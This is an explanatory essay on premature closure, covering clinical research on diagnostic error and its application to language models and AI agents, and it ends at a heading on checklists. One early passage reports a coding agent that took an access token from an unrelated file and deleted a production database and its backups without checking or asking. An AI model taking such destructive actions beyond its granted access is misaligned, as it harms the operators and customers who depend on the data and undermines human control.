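# Premature closure in AI agents and how to test information seeking

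## What premature closure means in medicine and in AI

Premature closure is the error of committing to a conclusion, or acting on it, before gathering available evidence that could have changed it. The term comes from research on medical diagnosis, where it describes a doctor who finds an explanation that fits the patient's symptoms, stops looking for others, and misses the disease the patient actually has. More recently, researchers have applied the term to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The error can do the most damage in agents, which are language models that work over several steps and use tools such as searches and command lines, because an agent may act on its conclusion before any person has read it.

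*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) describes a typical case. A previously healthy 44-year-old man came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy showed vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis and gave him steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system. He felt better, but repeated MRIs showed the masses growing. Over the following months the diagnosis went from provisional to certain in the chart and in the doctors' minds, and nobody reopened it. Four months after his first visit he came back disoriented and struggling to speak or understand speech. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor. Steroids relieve symptoms in many conditions, including tumors with swelling around them, and Newman-Toker suspects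 that the team read too much into the man's improvement.

In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for rental businesses. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. Instead of asking Crane what to do, it used an access token it found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent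 wrote that it had guessed, without checking whether the volume was shared between environments or reading the hosting company's documentation.

A model's explanation of its own behavior after the fact is weak evidence of what produced that behavior, and the rest of the account comes only from the party that was harmed. But if the reported order of events is right, the case resembles the medical one. The agent relied on a plausible assumption, presumably that the volume belonged only to staging, instead of making a check that could have refuted it. The doctors had contrary evidence for months and did not act on it, whereas the agent never looked for any. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which covers agents built to trace software faults in heavy vehicles, describes a similar tendency to stop at the first explanation that fits.

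### What counts as premature closure

Doctors usually begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, with a rough idea of how likely each one is. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes what follows as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, ask whether they know enough, and repeat the steps if they don't.

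Premature closure means leaving that cycle too soon, though medical authors place the failure at slightly different points. UCSF CODEX's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* describes a clinician who treats a working diagnosis as final and stops the work-up. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency care outside hospitals, describes judgments based on convincing but not decisive features. Other authors stress the failure to keep considering alternatives. An agent can make one of these mistakes without the others. It might list five possible causes of a fault and test none of them, or test one cause thoroughly and never consider another.

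The definition at the start of this section covers all of these cases, and it depends on three words. "Committing" means giving a final answer or taking an action that is hard to undo. Openly holding a working diagnosis does not count, and Newman-Toker thinks vasculitis was a reasonable working diagnosis for the man with the headache. "Available" excludes evidence that nobody could have obtained in time. "Change" means that the evidence could have changed the conclusion or the action, which excludes many possible tests.

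Suppose the man's doctors had ordered the second biopsy as soon as the masses grew, and it had again shown vasculitis. They would have kept the wrong diagnosis for longer, despite having investigated properly. Such errors are unavoidable wherever tests are imperfect, and calling them premature closure would make the term mean any error.

Hallucination, in which a model presents something false or baseless as fact, is a separate failure too. An agent that sees a genuine alert about high memory use, blames memory and never looks at the network has not hallucinated. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 reasoning failures, drawn up by reading how language models diagnose faults in cloud software. It lists "fabricated evidence" separately from anchoring, which it defines as fixing on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives. Medical authors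 use "anchoring" more narrowly, for clinging to an early impression when later information contradicts it. One failure can lead to the other. Qwen 3 4B, the second smallest model in the study, used its tools to explore the software system in only 23.4% of its runs under one step-by-step procedure, against an average of about 94.5% for the other models. When it skipped this step, it had to guess or make up the path along which the fault had spread.

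Stopping early can also be correct. The National Academies committee points out that clinicians can start treatment without certainty, once they have reduced uncertainty enough to choose well. Vasculitis carries a serious risk of stroke, so Newman-Toker defends treating the man while the diagnosis was still provisional. He also criticizes the team for doing an unnecessary CT scan of the head. CT misses most strokes, so a clear scan would have called for an MRI, and so would an abnormal one. The CT result could have changed the next step only if an MRI was not immediately available.

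Language models can also settle on an answer early. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made the small model Qwen3-4B give its answer at intermediate points in its written reasoning. The answer changed in only 32% of queries, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens (word fragments) on average. Cutting the reasoning off once the answer had settled reduced accuracy only slightly. This shows that a short deliberation can be enough, but the model gathered no outside evidence during those extra tokens, so the result does not justify skipping a database lookup.

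The opposite error is over-asking, or seeking more information when the evidence already settles the matter. *ClosureBench* (2026) measures this, among other things. It uses "closure" in a different sense, taken from logic, in which anything missing from a complete source is false. For example, someone who is not on a complete passenger list is not on the plane. Some models treated such cases as unknown and asked for more information, although the source had already settled the question.

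### Premature and right

Under the definition used here, a doctor who ignores the scans and sticks with vasculitis has closed prematurely even if the diagnosis turns out to be correct. So has an agent that deletes a volume without checking what is on it, even if the volume was safe to delete. The fault in both cases is the failure to check. If a test scores only outcomes, an agent that guesses well on easy tasks will look careful until it meets a hard one.

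The study by Riddell and colleagues gives some idea of how loosely the process and the result hang together. They used another model, GPT-5, to label reasoning failures in 3,073 runs. When a run showed anchoring, a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely than when it did not. That is a strong association, and it leaves room for anchored runs that found the right fault anyway. (All the models they tested were open ones, now well behind the best.)

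Definitions of diagnostic error have moved in the same direction. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces a shift from judging a diagnosis by what doctors learned later to identifying opportunities missed given the evidence at the time, whether or not the patient came to harm. The field still has no agreed definition.

Judging the process is hard because knowing the outcome affects the judgment. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder*, Zwaan and colleagues (2016) gave eight ambiguous cases to physicians who belonged to a society for improving diagnosis, and asked which cognitive biases they saw. The physicians could not agree on whether any were present, and they reported twice as many biases when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis. If people with a special interest in the subject cannot spot premature closure reliably, a test for AI systems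 should specify in advance which evidence is available and what that evidence would change, rather than depend on someone's impression that the model "jumped to conclusions".

### How often doctors' errors involve it

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, specialists in adult medicine. The cases came from hospital quality reviews, voluntary reports, and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety involved injury to the patient, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and noted the factors that contributed to each error.

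Seven of the 100 cases were "no fault" errors alone. In the other 93, Graber and colleagues counted 548 contributing factors, nearly six per case. Cognitive factors, meaning problems in how the doctors gathered or interpreted information, contributed to 74% of the 100 cases. System-related factors, such as poor procedures, teamwork or communication, contributed to 65%, so 46 cases must have had both. Premature closure, which they define as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis, was the most common single cause. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

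The 74% figure covers all cognitive factors, of which premature closure was only the most common. Premature closure usually occurred alongside other problems. In the vasculitis case, the pathologist's doubts about the first biopsy never properly reached the doctors treating the patient. Crane also blames a combination of problems in his account of PocketOS, including the agent's controls, an access token with far wider powers than his company realized, and backups that disappeared along with the original data.

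There are also reasons to doubt the ranking itself. A doctor who has never learned about a disease cannot consider it, and in a medical record this may look just like dropping it too soon. *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, which had more detailed information on how its subjects reasoned, found far more errors from missing knowledge or skill. Students know less than internists, but the study also raises the possibility that Graber and colleagues classified some gaps in knowledge as premature closure. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, which drew on physicians' reflections about their own mistakes, again found premature closure among the most common types, and it also notes that weak diagnostic skills may explain some of it. The difference matters for AI because an instruction to consider alternatives will not help a model that lacks the knowledge to think of the right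 one.

Finally, a collection of errors leaves out the cases in which doctors stopped just as early and were right, so it cannot be used to estimate how risky early stopping is.

### Carrying the term over to language models

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) starts from the medical meaning and defines the error for language models as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty". A model makes this error when it gives an answer, a recommendation or clinical guidance when it would have been safer to ask for clarification, abstain, escalate or refuse. Abstaining means declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer, and escalating means sending the patient to urgent care or to a human professional. All five models in the study made the error often.

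This is much wider than the medical idea. Handler and colleagues also include underspecified tasks, where the given information is compatible with more than one right answer. In one of their cases, a patient describes recurring hand tremors and gives almost no context. The model Grok 3 replied with a detailed differential diagnosis, interim advice and a recommendation for follow-up care. They use this to illustrate premature closure because the model answered without seeking the missing context. A doctor might object that premature closure means cutting short the search for possible causes, whereas Grok 3 listed several.

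In another, fully specified case, a user describes a five-year-old with textbook signs of appendicitis, then tells the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Some models complied, and some of their replies named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. The description already made the danger clear, so the models should have refused or insisted on a surgeon. The researchers' multiple-choice test also widens the term. They removed the correct option from half the questions and counted any choice on those questions as an error. Seeking more information could not have restored the correct option, so the test measures the ability to abstain.

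All of these failures are worth measuring in a medical chatbot. But a model could improve its combined score by refusing dangerous requests more often, without getting better at noticing what information it still needs.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 80% of the conclusions that a well-calibrated doctor or model holds with 80% confidence are true. Newman-Toker recommends that doctors assign a level of certainty to every diagnosis and compare it with their patients' outcomes. The same practice would help a model, but good calibration does not determine when to stop looking for information. A well-calibrated agent that is 95% sure a volume is safe to delete should still take a few seconds to check.

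### Where the comparison with doctors is loose

A doctor can question the patient, order a test, or wait a week and look again. Many tests of language models don't let the model gather more information. In the multiple-choice part of the study by Handler and colleagues, the models could only pick an option or abstain. In the open-ended part, judges scored a single reply, so a model could earn credit for asking a good question but never received an answer to it. Such tests show whether a model holds back from answering, but not whether it would have asked the right thing next or used the answer well. The comparison with doctors fits agents better, because an agent with tools can often look for the missing information, as the one at PocketOS could have.

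Doctors also have reasons not to delay a diagnosis. Appointments are short, partly because of how insurers and governments pay for them, and the National Academies committee warns that this can leave clinicians with an incomplete picture. Patients may get worse while they wait, and a further test such as a brain biopsy is dangerous. Some early stopping by doctors is a response to these pressures. A model isn't subject to these pressures. Its users wait and its operators pay for computing time, but it has no queue of patients, so if it answers too soon, the explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in its training or its instructions. An agent may also be able to take a second look with little difficulty when a busy clinic has no time for one.

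Doctors and AI models also learn from different material. Exam questions, such as the roughly 12,700 in MedQA drawn from US medical licensing exams, describe a patient whose relevant findings someone has already collected, and one of the answer options is correct. Published case reports are similarly tidy. A model that learned its medicine mostly from such material would have seen many examples of reaching the answer and few of noticing that a crucial fact was missing. It is hard to establish from outside whether this is true of any particular model. Medical students work through the same sort of questions, but they then spend years with patients who sometimes forget to mention their medication.

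## How doctors settle on a diagnosis too early

Doctors begin forming ideas about a diagnosis almost as soon as they meet a patient. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) traces this finding to Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, who observed physicians at work in the 1970s. The physicians came up with one or a few hypotheses within seconds, on very little information. Pelaccia and colleagues found that emergency doctors formed a quarter of their hypotheses before seeing the patient.

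Doctors' early guesses are often right. Gruppen and colleagues found that primary care doctors had the correct diagnosis from the patient's main complaint alone in 78% of cases. Medical students and experienced doctors both start with a few hypotheses and then test them, according to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*. Experienced doctors do better because their hypotheses are better.

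Premature closure can begin at any step: in forming the hypotheses, looking for findings, interpreting them or deciding when to stop.

### From first hypothesis to final diagnosis

*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent pain in his upper abdomen, which he puts down to stress. Five years ago he had surgery for prostate cancer, and nobody has checked recently whether it has come back. He drinks heavily and has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, a liver with an irregular surface and swollen ankles. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), but the old cancer is hard to ignore.

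If a doctor considers only returning cancer, the later steps will test for cirrhosis only by luck. Kourtidis and colleagues cite evidence that family doctors may miss cancers that they don't consider early on. The first idea can also come from someone else. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, gave medical interns six referral letters, some of which suggested a diagnosis. The interns listed 1.85 possible diagnoses on average when the letter suggested none, 1.52 when it suggested the right one and 1.42 when it suggested a wrong one. Their accuracy did not change significantly despite the shorter lists.

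The hypothesis then affects what the doctor looks for. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or believe mainly evidence that supports a suspected diagnosis. The lawyer's doctor might ask about bone pain, a sign that prostate cancer has spread, but never about alcohol. In their second experiment, Kourtidis and colleagues gave 248 family doctors short descriptions of patients, asked for a diagnosis and a certainty rating from 0 to 10, and then offered up to seven more findings. The doctors asked for about four. Each extra point of initial certainty was associated with about 8% fewer requests. The researchers had designed the findings to be uninformative, so doctors lost nothing by skipping them, but, as in a clinic, they couldn't have known that in advance.

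The hypothesis also affects how the doctor reads a finding. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) calls this "predecisional information distortion" and distinguishes making the leading diagnosis look stronger from making its rival look weaker. The family doctors in the study rated supposedly neutral findings as giving their first diagnosis a fair amount of support, and those who were more certain at the start saw more support. Doctors who began with a harmless diagnosis also saw more support than those who began with a serious one. Some of that difference may be sound reasoning, since a normal heart tracing does count slightly against heart disease. The effect of certainty is harder to explain this way.

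Anchoring, or clinging to a first impression, is easy to confuse with confirmation bias. An anchored doctor might feel that the liver is irregular, admit that this fits cirrhosis better, and still diagnose cancer. A doctor with confirmation bias would be more likely to interpret the irregularity as a sign that the cancer had spread, or not to examine the liver at all.

*Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways a doctor can stop investigating too soon. "Premature closure" means accepting a diagnosis and no longer considering alternatives. "Search satisfying" means finding something, possibly the right thing, and not looking for anything else. The paper's example is a doctor who finds one patch of the opioid fentanyl on a drowsy patient and does not check for others. Radiologists make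 the same mistake when they spot one nodule on a chest image and miss a second. A doctor can therefore make the right diagnosis and still stop too soon to treat the patient safely.

### What misleading information does to attention

Researchers have usually inferred premature closure from a wrong diagnosis or a short list of alternatives. Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe it directly by timing how long people spent reading a case. They wanted to test two accounts of how misleading information causes errors. If the information leads people to settle on an answer early, they should read the rest of the case faster, but if it makes them consider two competing diagnoses, they should read more slowly.

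Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Every case had one version without a misleading detail, one with the detail at the beginning, and one with it at the end. Each student saw four cases in each version and never saw the same case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the students moved on when they were ready. The researchers divided the time students spent by the number of words.

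| | No misleading detail | Detail early | Detail late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of answers that matched the misleading detail | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time, seconds per word | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |

Accuracy fell wherever the misleading detail appeared, and the share of answers that matched it more than doubled. Accuracy was lowest when the detail came early, but the difference between early and late was not statistically significant.

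Reading time fell significantly, by about 11%, only when the misleading detail came early. The drop was larger for the physical examination, from 0.486 to 0.410 seconds per word. This is what we would expect from premature closure, because the students reached that screen after seeing the misleading detail. They read it faster even though the competing diagnoses should have slowed them down.

Al Essa and colleagues note that students who read on only to confirm their first idea might also read faster, so the reading times do not separate premature closure from confirmation bias. The instructions may also have enlarged the effect by encouraging students to settle on a diagnosis early. Students were told to imagine a busy emergency room, to work as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy, and to bear in mind that first impressions are often correct. The participants were also students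 working from written cases, although earlier experiments with residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, produced a similar pattern of errors.

The experiment has other limitations. The reading time for the late detail lies halfway between the other two, and the researchers do not report a direct test of early against late. They also compare averages, without showing that the cases a student read quickly were the ones that student got wrong. Finally, every student received every finding, so the experiment measured how much attention they paid to evidence in front of them, which is related to information seeking but distinct from it.

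Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, questions whether the fall in accuracy shows a bias at all. To the student, the misleading detail is simply one more fact about the patient, and a rational reader should take it into account. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do this:

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how common the finding is under each diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of the lawyer's case makes cirrhosis six times as likely as returning cancer, and that a history of prostate surgery is ten times as common among patients with returning cancer as among those with cirrhosis. The history shifts the odds from 6 to 1 in favor of cirrhosis to 10 to 6 in favor of cancer, so a perfect reasoner would answer "cancer". Norman used AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the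 cirrhosis case and reports that it confirmed his argument.

This is a good objection to treating every wrong answer as a lapse. However, the order of the findings doesn't matter under Bayes' rule, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. A real difference in accuracy between early and late details would therefore count against Norman's explanation, but the difference in this experiment was too uncertain to do so. His argument also doesn't explain the faster reading.

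*Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2024) used eye tracking to record where 19 residents looked while they diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case came with a diagnosis that a colleague had supposedly suggested, and half of the suggestions were wrong. The residents had no time limit. They were right 57% of the time after a correct suggestion and 20% of the time after a wrong one.

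The residents took longer, on average, over the cases with a wrong suggestion. Most of the extra time came from the 22 readings in which a resident rejected the suggestion and found the correct diagnosis. Those readings took 86 seconds on average. When a wrong suggestion ended in a wrong diagnosis, the residents took 71 seconds, about the same as the 68 or 69 seconds they spent after a correct suggestion. Those who recovered from a wrong suggestion also looked longer at the findings that favored the right diagnosis, 6.3 seconds compared with about 4 in the other groups.

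So the residents who made the error read at the ordinary pace, and those who avoided it read more slowly. This doesn't contradict the result from the students, who were less experienced, were told to hurry, and had no explicit suggestion to accept or reject. But it means that unusually fast reading is not a reliable sign of premature closure, since a doctor may give a case a normal amount of attention when it needs more.

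### Faulty habits or missing knowledge

The eye-tracking result also has two possible explanations. Some residents may have discovered the error by looking harder at the right findings, or they may have looked there because they already knew which findings mattered. Staal and colleagues think the second is more likely, partly because experts reading medical images also look longer at the relevant areas. Researchers who study diagnostic error are divided over the same question.

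Some researchers blame misdiagnoses on the way doctors think. In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, Croskerry and Campbell (2021) examined 30 serious misdiagnoses from two emergency departments, using detailed accounts from the doctors involved. They counted 168 instances of bias, an average of 5.6 per case. Anchoring was the most common, with 16 instances, and premature closure and confirmation bias had 10 each. Anchoring tended to be the first bias in a case, with premature closure coming later. They found definite gaps in knowledge in only five cases. In one, a resident didn't know that a normal chest X-ray cannot rule out a blood clot in the lung.

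Croskerry and Campbell conclude that when doctors misdiagnose, they usually have the knowledge they need but fail to apply it. Graber and colleagues had reached a similar view in their study of internists, which found that faulty knowledge was uncommon. This view remains standard in teaching. For example, Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new emergency residents, attributes medical errors largely to faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge.

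Norman, Schmidt and Mamede take the opposing view. Schmidt and Mamede also co-authored the paper on the reading-time experiment. Al Essa and colleagues deny that premature closure is a bias in its own right. They argue that it follows from a doctor's confidence in an early, misleading hypothesis, and that a lack of knowledge makes the doctor vulnerable. They cite earlier experiments in which misleading information had no effect on physicians who knew enough about the diseases in question, especially the findings that distinguish each disease from others that look like it.

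The two sides partly mean different things by "knowledge". Croskerry and Campbell looked for facts that a doctor didn't know. If a doctor knows a disease in detail but doesn't think of it, they treat that as a separate problem. But a doctor might describe cirrhosis well and still not know that spider-shaped vessels make it more likely than cancer in a patient like the lawyer. Someone interviewing the doctor after the error could easily record this as a failure to consider cirrhosis, while Norman's side would call it a gap in knowledge.

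Some evidence fits the knowledge account better. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, how well someone diagnoses one case does not predict how well they diagnose another. If certain doctors habitually stopped too soon, they should do so across cases. The finding fits more easily with the idea that everyone shares the tendency and particular cases trigger it. Lack of knowledge could also explain many of the students' errors, since they scored only 0.27 even when nothing was there to mislead them.

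Other evidence favors the habits account. Prakash and colleagues observed 25 first-year doctors over 70 simulated emergencies, with a mannequin as the patient and actors as staff. Near the end of each session, a senior colleague came in and asked the doctor to explain the case. All of the doctors knew how the conditions in the scenarios present, at least well enough to recognize a description of them, although many had gaps in their knowledge of treatment. Yet the assessors saw premature closure in 78.6% of the sessions.

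Premature closure probably depends on both a doctor's knowledge and their habits. A doctor who doesn't know which findings separate two diseases may see no reason to keep looking. The experiments with misleading details support the idea that this specific knowledge matters, but they don't show that lacking it explains most errors in hospitals, where doctors are also tired, busy and dependent on what colleagues tell them. Croskerry and Campbell's cases come from real hospitals, but their count depends on recognizing biases in hindsight.

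### Labels applied after the outcome is known

Identifying individual biases in a case is difficult. Zwaan and colleagues found that physicians saw twice as many biases when a case seemed to end in a wrong diagnosis. The physicians also agreed on individual biases hardly more often than chance would predict, scoring from 0.000 to 0.044 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

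*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that reviewers who know the correct diagnosis tend to overestimate how probable it was at the time. Once the reviewer knows that the lawyer has cirrhosis, the irregular liver looks decisive and the doctor who passed over it looks careless.

Croskerry and Campbell answer that hindsight is not the same as hindsight bias. People have to look back to learn from experience, and they can do so fairly if they assess the information objectively and know the subject well. They also call every bias they identified only "probable", since nobody can see a bias directly. This is a reasonable defense of reviewing errors but a weaker one of the numbers, because all 30 cases were known failures, with no correct diagnoses for comparison.

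The method of counting can also change the ranking. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 physicians about their most memorable diagnostic error and gave them a list of ten biases. They blamed premature closure in 58.5% of cases, just behind anchoring at 60%. Kunitomo, Harada and Watari (2022), in *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room*, gave 387 physicians the same list, and premature closure wasn't in the top four, so it accounted for less than 11.4%.

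Part of the gap probably arises because physicians in the first survey named about three biases per error, whereas the percentages in the second add up to roughly 100, which suggests one bias per error. Kunitomo and colleagues suggest that their respondents remembered cases they had struggled with, which would leave out cases where the answer seemed obvious. Their list of biases also had no entry for lack of knowledge, so their survey could not help settle the dispute about causes.

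Clearer criteria can improve agreement. The two assessors in the simulation study trained together on ten sessions and used a form with fairly specific items, such as whether the doctor kept the same diagnosis after a nurse or patient hinted at another. They agreed well on every error except overconfidence. But the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 of the 70 sessions, so at least 42 sessions with a correct diagnosis must also have been labeled as premature closure. Either stopping early was usually harmless in these scenarios, or the form counted a good deal of efficient diagnosis as error, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

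### Confidence and the decision to stop

Doctors could stop investigating at the right time without a formal rule if their confidence tracked their accuracy, because they would feel unsure in difficult cases and keep looking. In *Bold and Wrong*, Meyer and colleagues (2013) tested whether this happens by giving 118 American internists two easier and two harder written cases. The information arrived in four stages, from the history to the definitive tests, and after each stage the internists gave their diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

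The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones. Accuracy fell by about 90%, while confidence fell by about 11%. This comparison holds even if a score of 6.4 doesn't mean that a doctor expects to be right 64% of the time.

Other experiments give mixed results on how well doctors sense their own errors. The interns who read referral letters were somewhat more confident when they were right (6.51 out of 10) than when they were wrong (6.00). The residents in the eye-tracking experiment were between 64% and 67% confident, regardless of whether they were right or whether the suggestion had helped or misled them. But they gave those ratings after finishing all the cases, so the ratings may not reflect how confident they were when they decided to stop reading.

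Doctors seem to use their confidence to decide whether to keep investigating. Meyer and colleagues found that more confident internists asked for fewer additional tests. Kourtidis and colleagues found that family doctors who were more certain at the start requested fewer findings, and each extra point of initial certainty went with about a one-third reduction in the odds of changing the diagnosis. These are associations, and a doctor's confidence is sometimes justified. But if confidence barely falls when a case gets harder, doctors who stop once they feel sure enough will stop at much the same point in easy and hard cases.

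The internists noticed the difficulty and asked for reference materials more often in the harder cases. But they mostly did not order more tests or consult a colleague.

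## Whether time-outs, checklists and reflection help doctors

If doctors' confidence barely drops in difficult cases, they need something other than doubt to prompt them to reconsider a diagnosis. Researchers have tried the diagnostic time-out, a planned pause to review the working diagnosis and its alternatives. They have also tried checklists of possible diagnoses, and deliberate reflection, a written exercise in weighing the evidence for each possibility.

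*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 patients in Swiss hospitals. In 40 of the 52 cases the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis, and in 31 they had failed to order appropriate tests, so at least 19 cases involved both failures. Time-outs, checklists or reflection might therefore help by bringing the missing diagnosis to mind, prompting the missing test, or giving the doctor time to think.

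### What the procedures involve

The Hospitalist's *PHM 2024 Session Recap* describes the time-out as a deliberate review of the patient's signs, symptoms, treatment and test results to question the leading diagnosis. A doctor can do this for any patient at any time, so the hard part is deciding when. Webber, Motta-Calderon and Fausone, in *iDISCERN, a DIGITAL DIAGNOSTIC TIME-OUT APPLICATION*, let residents choose when to use their tool. The tool prompted them to summarize the patient's problem, rank the possible diagnoses and state how uncertain they were. Residents mostly used it when they were unsure of the diagnosis or the patient was getting worse.

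Huang, Kriegel and colleagues (2018) used a fixed trigger instead in *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*. Clinicians at a primary care practice received an alert when they were seeing an urgent care patient who had already come to urgent care in the past two weeks. A quick return can mean that the first diagnosis was wrong. A fixed trigger has an advantage if confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a doctor who feels sure has no reason to call a time-out.

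AHRQ PSNet's *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (2014) summarizes a proposal by Ely, Graber and Croskerry for three kinds of checklist, covering general good thinking habits, common pitfalls, and diagnoses to consider. Most of the trials below tested lists of diagnoses. For a complaint such as chest pain, the doctor reads through the conditions that could cause it and considers whether any deserves more thought.

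Deliberate reflection is the most detailed of these procedures. According to Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, the doctor reads the case and gives an initial diagnosis, then goes back and lists:

1. the findings that support the diagnosis
2. the findings that count against it
3. the findings that the doctor would expect if it were true, but that are absent.

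The doctor then names an alternative diagnosis and makes the same lists for it, does this again for any other alternatives, and ranks all the diagnoses by likelihood.

For the lawyer with abdominal pain from the previous section, a doctor who first suspected returning prostate cancer would list the old surgery in its favor and the spider-shaped blood vessels against it. If the lawyer had no bone pain, that would go on the third list. For cirrhosis, the doctor would list the vessels, the irregular liver and the heavy drinking in its favor. But the exercise gives the doctor no new facts, and it helps only if the doctor thinks of cirrhosis and knows what the vessels mean.

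### Time-outs in clinics and hospitals

Most studies of time-outs are small pilots that tested whether clinicians would use them and recorded what they did afterwards. The study by Huang and colleagues included nine physicians in its first phase, and 16 physicians and two nurse practitioners in its second. They received 135 alerts and responded to 82 (61%). Clinicians reported new actions as a result of 13% of the alerts.

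The researchers also checked patients' charts six months later and found that the diagnosis differed from the initial working diagnosis in 13% of cases. This matches the earlier percentage only by coincidence, since that one came from clinicians' reports of what they did and this one counts changed diagnoses, whatever the reason. The study had no comparison group for these changes, so it cannot show whether the pauses prevented any errors. In focus groups, the clinicians described the pauses as brief, but thought they would be more useful in real time and for patients at higher risk of diagnostic error.

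Webber and colleagues invited 146 residents to use their digital time-out. Thirty-one enrolled, and 21 of them completed 84 time-outs, which often led to new laboratory tests, imaging, medication or further questions. The residents also became less uncomfortable with uncertainty, judging by questionnaires from before and after. This change is hard to interpret, because a doctor who is comfortable with uncertainty may admit it more easily but may also feel less need to resolve it.

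In some newer hospital programs, a second person starts the pause. *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that trained nurses on a 48-bed children's unit to call time-outs. Beforehand, 28% of the 90 nurses surveyed said at least one of their patients in the past eight weeks would have benefited from a time-out. Over the next six months, the nurses called 13. Six led to more investigation, and two to escalation of the patient's care.

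Another approach is the "diagnostic cross-check", a structured conversation with a colleague. *Local Implementation of a National Diagnostic Cross Check Intervention* (Bond, Barbouche and colleagues) describes its use at one hospital. When a patient suddenly deteriorates and staff call the rapid response team, a trained colleague offers to talk through the diagnosis with the treating doctor. These conversations changed the diagnostic plan in 18% of cases, and 65% of the doctors who completed one found it useful. In *Training Hospitalists to Conduct Peer-to-Peer Diagnostic Cross-Checks* (Bond, Auerbach and colleagues), 52 doctors from 13 hospitals took the training, and the pilot produced 125 cross-checks. The paper reports high satisfaction but no results on accuracy.

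All these pilots show that clinicians sometimes act differently after a pause, but not that the new actions were better. A doctor who orders a scan after a time-out may have caught a missed cancer or ordered an unnecessary test.

One hospital study did measure errors. *An EHR integrated intervention to prevent diagnostic errors in acute care* tested a program that combined a five-step time-out, a patient questionnaire and an algorithm that flagged patients at high risk of a diagnostic error. Doctors reviewed the records of 339 patients from before the program and 336 from after it began. The estimated error rate fell from 20.9% to 16.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from a 52% reduction in the odds of an error to a 47% increase. A later summary of the study, by Garber, Lam and colleagues, reports fewer harmful errors among high-risk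 patients, but this comes from an unplanned subgroup analysis, and the COVID-19 pandemic separated the two periods. The study also could not have shown which part of the program was responsible for any improvement.

A larger study is under way. Washington University's *Hospitalists take next steps to Implement Diagnostic Accuracy Improvements* gives October 6, 2025 as the launch date for cross-checks at a group of academic hospitals. The group had found that 1 in 13 medical inpatients could have received an accurate diagnosis sooner. According to the trial record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Achieving diagnostic excellence through prevention and teamwork*, the study will include 7,200 patients and compare the 12 months before the program with the 36 months after it starts. That is enough patients to detect a fairly small change, but without randomization it will be hard to separate the program's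 effect from other changes at those hospitals over the four years.

### Checklists of possible diagnoses

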